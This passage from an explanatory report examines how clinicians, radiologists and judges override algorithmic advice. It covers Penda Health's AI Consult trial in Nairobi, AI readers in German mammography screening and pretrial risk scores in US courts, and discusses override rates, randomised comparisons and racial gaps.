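This is close to an override rate, but the denominator includes visits that never had a red alert. A visit can also end with a red alert because the clinician rejected the advice, clicked past it or never saw it. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by entering a missing detail, without changing the patient's care.

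The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many visits would end in red if clinicians never saw the alerts. To find out, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran in the background without showing its alerts.

At first, both groups had left-in-red rates between 35% and 40%, so the alerts that clinicians were supposed to see had hardly more effect than the hidden ones. A log from the first group alone would have looked like mass rejection of the advice, but some clinicians had probably not seen it in time. The software had slowed under the load, and some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the drugs.

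Penda rewrote the software so that it responded in under three seconds on average, and in March it began a coaching campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The faster software and the coaching came too close together for their effects to be separated. Among the clinicians with the lowest rates, the rate fell from 20% to zero, but among those with the highest, it rose again toward the end.

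Part of the gap seems to come from clinicians with the tool setting off fewer alerts. The share of visits that *started* red, meaning that the model's first output for some part of the record was red, fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The groups therefore differed by 10 to 15 points at the start of visits, compared with 20 points at the end. An override rate would miss this benefit, because a clinician who no longer makes the mistake gets no alert to accept. By the end of the study, at most 57% of visits with a red alert ended red in the group with the tool (20 out of at least 35 per 100 visits).

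Shadow mode can leave clinicians unaware of dangers that the software detects. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in which AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination. An infant with low oxygen died in the group that had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

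### Fewer errors in the records

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records from the study's 39,849 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Roughly 49% of their visits had a treatment error, compared with 57% for the other group, or one fewer for every 14 visits. In the first month, when clinicians with the tool were leaving nearly as many visits in red as their colleagues without it, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both.

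The raters' judgments also allow a rough check of the colours. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of cases where the final output on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who left a treatment plan in red was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, although about a third of these plans had no serious error. A green checkmark was only weak reassurance. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% for every colour, so the colours did not help to identify errors.

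The true improvement may be smaller than the measured one. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, the category that depends most on how much the clinician writes down. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, wrong prescriptions also became less common, and longer notes are a less convincing explanation for that.

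### The trial and the 23% figure

A randomized trial began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they agreed with the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times higher with the tool.

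The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

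Both results come from the same data. The 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure (an odds ratio of 0.77) after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

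An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose treatment at one clinic fails for 33 of 1,100 patients with the tool (3%) and 16 of 400 without it (4%). At a clinic with healthier patients, it fails for 1 of 100 with the tool (1%) and 9 of 600 without it (1.5%). The failure rate is lower with the tool at both clinics, but the combined rate is 2.8% with the tool and 2.5% without it, because most patients treated with the tool came from the clinic with the higher failure rates. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi.

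The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues translate their estimate into five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not establish that AI Consult prevents treatment failures, and the higher raw rate is not good evidence that it causes them.

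This is compatible with the fall in errors. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the 2025 study, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most errors in primary care evidently do not lead to a failure within two weeks. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably also used AI Consult during the earlier rollout, and any habits they kept would have narrowed the gap.

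Patients' behaviour is an even less reliable guide to whether the clinician was right. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Many patients may have wanted the inappropriate drugs.

### Who was right about the red alerts

The six physicians in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified. The table combines Agweyu and colleagues' counts for each step.

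| Advice in the red alert | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All alerts (1,000) | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Response judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 |

Clinicians fully followed about a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts and rejected a little under a quarter. Physicians who reviewed the 232 rejections thought only 18 (8%) were justified. In Seoul, where few of the rule-based warnings were relevant, reviewers judged nearly all the overrides justified. Doctors who have learned from such systems that most pop-ups are pointless would be badly wrong to treat AI Consult's red alerts the same way.

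The clinicians' apparent ability to tell good advice from bad depends on how partly followed alerts are counted. If only outright rejection counts as an override, clinicians overrode 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the sound ones. That suggests they could sometimes tell the two apart, though 42 unsafe alerts are too few for a precise estimate. If partly following the advice also counts, the difference disappears, with clinicians overriding 79% of the unsafe alerts and 80% of the sound ones.

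The 8% figure may be too harsh on the clinicians. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from a company that works on clinical AI, sorts overrides by cause. A clinician may have information the AI lacks, or may read the same facts differently. They may agree with the advice but have no time to carry it out, or have to follow a local protocol. They may also lack the skill or confidence to act on it. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug might refer a patient to a cardiologist even when the AI correctly recommends starting the drug.

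Only the first two causes imply that the clinician thought the advice was wrong for the patient, and reviewers who rely on the record tend to miss the first. In the 2025 study's survey, Penda's clinicians asked for advice that accounted for which drugs were available locally. One complained that the tool showed red for an injected drug even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. Advice can also be appropriate but add nothing to what the clinician already planned to do. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that a yellow alert had led her to discover an infant's heart defect. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

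Clinicians' private information about patients probably doesn't explain most of the 206 rejections of sound advice. Penda's managers had reviewed the red alerts during the first rollout and found them generally good, and the share that clinicians left unresolved fell when the software improved and the clinicians received coaching. Their private information would not have changed much in those few weeks. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so a newer model might produce fewer unsafe alerts, which would make indiscriminate rejection more harmful.

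### Radiologists and mammograms

Disagreements are easier to settle in breast cancer screening, because a biopsy can show who was right. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites who could choose, case by case, whether to use an AI program. The program tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these without help, and if they found nothing suspicious, the program showed an alert and marked the area that looked abnormal.

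Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the program selected 3,959 mammograms for the safety net but showed only 2,233 alerts, mainly because radiologists had already found many of the others suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and rejected 1,156, an override rate of 52%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so the AI was right and the radiologist's first reading was wrong in at least 204 of the 2,233 disagreements.

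Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejections were right. The rejected alerts did not lead to further tests, so a missed cancer would come to light only through symptoms or at a later screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years. If 2% of the rejected alerts marked real cancers, radiologists would have dismissed alerts for about 23 cancers. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become invasive, so finding them was not a clear gain.

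Radiologists also disagreed with the program in the other direction, sending 8,032 mammograms it had tagged as normal to the consensus conference. In some of these cases, the radiologist who raised the concern may not have seen the tag. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer. There were about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. By the rule set out earlier, the recalls were worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall, not counting the radiologists' time.

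After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The adjustment had to correct for a large imbalance between the groups. Some radiologists used the AI program to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI program lacked a convenient zoom function. In the control group, the safety net would have flagged another 3,140 mammograms, but no radiologist saw those alerts. Override rates don't count disagreement that takes the form of avoiding the tool altogether.

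The 52% figure also depends on where the developer set the threshold for an alert. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a different program on 15,356 women at six German sites. The program flagged 8% of them. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from either radiologist or the program sent the case to the conference. Subtracting the published totals separates the cases by who or what flagged them.

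| Who flagged the mammogram | Sent to conference | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
| One or both radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 |

Mammograms that both the AI and radiologists flagged were much more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis than those that only one of them flagged. The figure was 25% when both flagged a mammogram, compared with about 1.2% when only the AI did and about 1.2% when only radiologists did.

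The conference overrode 83% of the AI-only flags but only 60% of the radiologist-only flags, although the two kinds led to cancer diagnoses at nearly the same rate. One possible reason is that the radiologists who had raised a concern sat in the conference and could argue for it. The members may also have been good at picking out the few AI flags that pointed to cancer, as cancer was found in 1 in 15 women recalled after an AI-only flag, compared with 1 in 32 recalled after a radiologist-only flag. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the study counted a woman as cancer-free if the conference dismissed her case.

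The AI and the radiologists also missed different cancers. All nine invasive cancers only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. A hospital that judged the radiologists' overrides only by the number of cancers would overlook this difference.

A threshold that works in one population may also fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography program at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting patient care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the program needed new thresholds. If the sites had used the program in patient care immediately, radiologists would have received badly calibrated alerts, and their override rate would have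 partly reflected the poor calibration.

### Antibiotics and sepsis

Hospital treatment decisions can seldom be checked against anything as clear as a biopsy, but researchers can test clinicians on written cases instead. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals whether 12 patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. For some cases, the clinicians also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a program that applied national guidelines.

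In most cases the advice made little difference to the decision. When the researchers deliberately made the AI wrong, clinicians often kept to their own view. The advice had its clearest effect in a case where both programs advised against switching. Most clinicians who didn't see the advice chose to switch, while most who saw it did not. Across all cases, the advice made clinicians less likely to switch, which suggests that they follow a recommendation more readily when it favours caution. Half of them denied that the AI had changed their decisions, and they opened its explanations only 9% of the time.

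This result is more encouraging than the Penda trial, but the clinicians knew they were in an experiment, were given the relevant information and spent about two and a half minutes on each case. A clinical officer in Nairobi may see five or six patients an hour and also has to examine them. The experiment shows that clinicians can resist bad advice under good conditions, but not that they do so at work.

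Singh and colleagues describe another experiment, in which intensive care clinicians received AI recommendations on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some clinicians ignored the advice, some relied on it, some weighed it against their own view, and some adopted only part of it. Partial adoption resembles the most common response to AI Consult's red alerts, and a log with only "accept" and "reject" options would record it incorrectly.

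Field data on sepsis alarms and other scores that predict deterioration are harder to interpret than mammography data, because successful treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have shown the alarm was right. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, staff treat 60 early, and 55 of the 60 stay well. Early treatment may have saved those 55, or they may never have been in danger. Withholding the score at random, as in the Dane County bail experiment, would show whether it helps on average, but staff would not see some alerts about patients in danger, as happened with the patient with chest pain in Nairobi.

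## Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a *pretrial risk score*, which estimates the chance of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is the problem of selective outcomes described earlier. But many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and researchers can use this to estimate some of the missing outcomes.

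### From points to a recommendation

Most pretrial scores are checklists. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12-question checklist Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. A defendant received 7 points for another pending case and 3 for a past conviction for escape. A past misdemeanor conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address each added 2 points, and a past felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

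A defendant with a pending case, a past misdemeanor, a history of drug abuse and no settled address would score 13, which is moderate risk. From June 2011, state law recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A past felony conviction would raise the score to 14, which is high risk, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A court officer told the judge only "moderate" or "high" over the phone, so these two very similar defendants would have sounded quite different.

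The points estimate risk, but someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Kentucky's threshold for recommending release without money bail covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only about 32% of defendants that way. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. Some overrides therefore reflect disagreement about how much risk is tolerable, even when the judge accepts the estimate.

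Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that gave defendants two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both scores were based on facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record, pending charges and parole status. Defendants with the lowest scores were recommended for release with no conditions (25% of cases), those with middle scores for release with check-ins by phone or in person (59%), and those with a new-arrest score of 6 for detention (16%).

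The judge's report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including the defendant's race, gender, address and phone number, and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial services officer could add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness or signs of mental illness, and did so in about 10% of cases. The officer could also recommend overriding the algorithm, nearly always in favor of detention. Judges usually decided from this report before the video hearing, which took less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of the information the judges had, which is unusual in studies of overrides.

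### How often judges override

The city's data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A stricter definition of release would raise the 12% figure. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if they got out at any point before trial, including by paying bail. The algorithm never recommends money bail, yet judges had set it for 37% of the defendants who got out. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for a low-risk defendant, who must put down 10%. The case counts as deference if the defendant can pay the $500 and as an override otherwise.

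Figures from New York City use a stricter definition, under which only release without any conditions counts as following a recommendation to release. The city's tool predicts whether a defendant will attend every court date. It recommends release without conditions, recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table shows how often judges overrode the first two recommendations, which are the only ones that can be overridden.

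| Charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 17% | 25% |

Judges seem to have reacted strongly to the charge. Among violent felonies, they overrode 89% of release recommendations in weapons cases and 52% in assault cases. The score needed for a release recommendation is already higher for violent felonies, even though people charged with them are more likely than others to return to court.

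Goh and colleagues can't tell whether the judges looked at the recommendations. Judges who never read them would produce a similar table if they released most people charged with misdemeanors and set conditions for most people charged with violent felonies.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does may still override it to release more of them. Another judge may release as many defendants as the algorithm recommends but choose different ones. To measure how well judges choose, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

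Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants. The researchers rank all 1,000 by risk score and assume that the algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest scores. They then calculate

judge's effect = misconduct rate among the judge's 800 − misconduct rate among the algorithm's 800.

A positive result means the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A different tolerance for risk alone would produce a result of zero.

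Court records contain the misconduct rate for the defendants the judge released. They don't contain the rate for the 800 defendants the algorithm would release, because the judge will have jailed some of them. The court's staffing helps fill this gap. About 60 judges take turns in a court that never closes. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge is close to random, so all the judges see a similar mix of people.

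If a judge released everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's records would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. The same rate would apply to other judges' defendants in that group, because the defendants are similar. Few judges release everyone in a group, so the researchers estimate this rate. They plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

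In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at full release, which is the estimate for the whole group. The researchers repeat this for a range of score cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used. Finally, they correct for luck, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance.

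Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse and a few did better

Overall, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. That is about 15% more misconduct, or 300 extra incidents a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

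Nearly 70% of judges could have done at least as well by drawing names at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 40% or close to 100%.

The researchers also estimate that if judges had released everyone, 14.7% would have committed misconduct. Among the 83% of defendants who actually got out, the rate was 15.9%. Taken literally, these numbers imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. That is hard to believe, and the margin of error is wide enough to allow a rate of about 20% among the jailed. Even at 20%, the judges would have been only slightly better than chance at picking whom to jail. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been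 free.)

Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the earlier half, it was on average about 0.7 points above it in the later half.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy, and experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers tested several characteristics and the result was barely statistically significant.

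Judges elsewhere have made similar mistakes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that also used random assignment. The judges in that study tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model that imitated the judges' usual decisions would have prevented more crime than the judges did, presumably because it left out their inconsistencies.

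### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm. All other judges went into the better group, so it includes some who were probably mediocre. Even so, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

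The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar cases, so the researchers suspected that private information explained why one group did better. They trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts that the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The part of the decisions that the models failed to predict therefore helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones.

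Some of this extra information was in the officers' reports. The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or people with aggravating factors, although both did predict misconduct. Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey, in which the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances, and less weight to race.

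The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release was accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

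Private information may not explain all of the better judges' advantage. They ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often, while the weaker judges set money bail 10 points more often. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, the better judges may have been good at managing defendants as well as predicting their behavior. Skill at managing defendants would still be a reason to let them override the algorithm, but it would not show that they were better at spotting risk.

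### Do judges pursue only the legal aim?

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the lines can be extended to the point where every defendant is released. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge, and made assumptions in the judges' favor beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The assumption about the judges' aims is more open to dispute. The study treats every decision to jail a defendant as a prediction of misconduct, and by law judges in this city may consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. But a judge who jailed some defendants as punishment, or to protect a particular victim, could look as if they were choosing at random, even if they pursued those aims skillfully.

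Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. To allow for judges who care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, they examined missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately and found similar results. When they weighted each incident by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. To allow for judges who favor certain kinds of defendant, they compared subgroups by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every subgroup. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial equality.

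These tests would detect an aim that applied to a whole category of defendants or misconduct. They would probably miss one that varied from case to case, such as a judge's concern about a threat one defendant had made. The researchers reply that a judge with other aims is still failing at the only aim the law allows. That is a fair answer about whether judges do their legal job, but it doesn't establish that they are bad at predicting behavior.

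Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, but assumed less about what judges want, and concluded that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This figure is a minimum and comes from a different set of judges than the 90% estimate, so the two don't contradict each other. But it suggests that much of the gap between the estimates depends on what one assumes about judges' aims.

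The legal argument is weaker in courts with broader aims. Judges who sentence convicted offenders may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence, which a risk score leaves out. Even in bail cases, New York's law tells judges to consider whether the alleged crime caused serious harm and whether the defendant has a history of using or possessing guns, and the city's tool includes neither. Judges may have overridden the tool in some weapons cases because they were applying these factors, although Goh and colleagues argue that the law ultimately permits only what is needed to ensure that defendants return to court.

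### When judges follow the score more often

If most overrides are mistakes, judges who override less should get better results. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organization RAND, found that judges varied widely in how often they followed the tool. When it recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Observable characteristics such as the judges' age, district and previous job explained only half of this variation.

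Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Yet defendants assigned to the judges who released more people were no more likely to reoffend. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who seldom followed the tool could release more people without endangering the public. These judges departed from the tool partly because they counted a criminal record or a serious charge more heavily against defendants than it did.

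This is good evidence that many of the detentions were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the score helps. A judge who releases nearly everyone will agree with most recommendations to release, even without reading them. The comparison shows that lenient judges did no harm, but they might have been just as lenient without a score.

Measuring the effect of the score itself takes an experiment, such as the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors and is used in more than 40 counties. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial found no significant difference between judges' errors with the score and without it.

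The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. As described earlier, showing the score raised agreement with it only from about 70% to about 75%. If the score changed 5.6% of decisions and three quarters of those changes were improvements, errors would have fallen by less than three percentage points. With 1,891 cases and an outcome that occurs about 30% of the time, chance alone can produce a difference of about four points. The trial shows that the score had little influence, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the advice was good.

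In the same trial, the score's recommendations were wrong more often than judges' unaided decisions, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. This need not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two comparisons treat the algorithm's threshold differently. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so a badly placed threshold couldn't count against it. The Dane County comparison used the recommendations as they were. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still have a threshold that is too harsh.

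### Recommendations as protection from blame

Mistaken leniency is easier to detect than needless harshness, and it can put a bail judge in the news. A recommendation to release could make leniency safer for the judge, who can say the decision followed official advice.

Albright used Kentucky's 2011 law to test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions even when it gives them no new information about the defendant. Judges there already had access to the risk levels, and the law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how officials calculated the risk. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among those defendants. It hardly changed among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation.

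The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, so part of the rise could have come from information that was new to them. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff score of 14. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Afterward the gap was 12.7 points. That 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the base rate of 16%.

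Albright estimated how often judges had ignored the risk levels by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggest that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk cutoff. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge can't have learned much about them from the label "low risk", yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

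So the recommendation seems to have changed decisions in some way other than by informing judges. Protection from blame is a plausible explanation, but Albright inferred it and did not measure it. The same rise would be expected if judges were respecting the legislature's wishes, or if they found it easier to agree than to give a reason for refusing, although a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough.

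The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Some New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation to detain can make leniency more dangerous for the official. If so, whoever sets the threshold for that recommendation has more influence than the word "advisory" implies, and judges who follow it may be protecting their careers rather than agreeing with it.

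Even after the law took effect, Kentucky judges still required money bail for roughly half of the defendants who were recommended for release without it.

### Racial gaps in overrides

A tool can give similar advice about Black and white defendants and still leave a racial gap if judges override it more often for one group. In New York City, the tool recommended release without conditions for 78% of Black and Hispanic people charged with violent felonies and 77% of white people. The table shows what judges did in those cases.

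| Violent felonies where the tool recommended release without conditions | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The gap between Black and white defendants in release without conditions was 17 percentage points. It fell to 9 when Goh and colleagues controlled for criminal history, housing and other factors. Judges were giving extra weight to old warrants, past convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias, or details missing from the data, which had only broad categories of charge and did not include the bail the prosecutor requested.

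In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants appeared after the law introduced recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky study, reports that judges had previously released Black and white defendants without money bail at nearly the same rate, about 30%. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the law gave the same advice for everyone with the same score.

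Most of this difference was between judges, because those in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed for differences in how each judge responded, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A statewide racial gap can therefore arise even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation, but doesn't test this.

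Black defendants in Kentucky also had higher risk scores on average. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues also found that racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell 10 points for non-white defendants after a shocking case and less than one point for white defendants. But about a third of the judges there produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have, so overrides don't always widen those gaps.

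### Arrests and simple scores

Most pretrial scores treat a new arrest as a sign of a new crime. But police never hear about many crimes, and they patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, so a score built on arrests may exaggerate the danger from someone who lives in a heavily policed area. A judge who corrected for this could be right about the defendant and still look wrong in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend relying more on outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on the police. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city did about as badly when measured on missed court dates alone, so flawed arrest data can't be the main reason they did worse than the algorithm. Missed court dates are also a flawed measure, because they count a parent who couldn't find childcare the same as a fugitive.

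A more general objection is that a checklist is a poor stand-in for modern AI. Researchers often measure a score by how often it ranks a defendant who later misbehaved as riskier than one who didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools were right 64% to 73% of the time, which is useful but far from impressive.

Most judges did worse than the algorithm, even though a weak tool should be easy to beat. Angelova and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same facts about each defendant. It reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. A more sophisticated method may add little when it has so few facts about each person.

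Newer AI could gain more by reading what the checklists ignore, such as the officer's notes on mental illness or threats. Those notes contain some of the private information that seems to have given the better judges their advantage. None of these studies tested such a system, but judges may not have that advantage over software that reads the same file.

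## Loan officers and credit models

Lenders use credit models to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, which may be converted to a score. The lender chooses a cutoff, and the software recommends approving applicants on the safe side of it and rejecting the others. Some systems also recommend an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period, so an officer can follow the recommendation to lend but change the terms.

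A loan officer can override the model by approving an applicant it rejects or rejecting one it accepts. Suppose a lender earns $14,000 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $40,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of default is below about 26%. The model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 30% and recommends rejection. In an interview, the officer learns that the applicant's son will help with the payments, and correctly lowers the estimate to 15%. This changes the expected result of approving the loan from a $2,200 loss to a $5,900 profit. The override is a good decision even if the borrower later defaults. But an officer who earns a bonus for every approval would have a reason to approve the loan even if the chance of default were still 30%.

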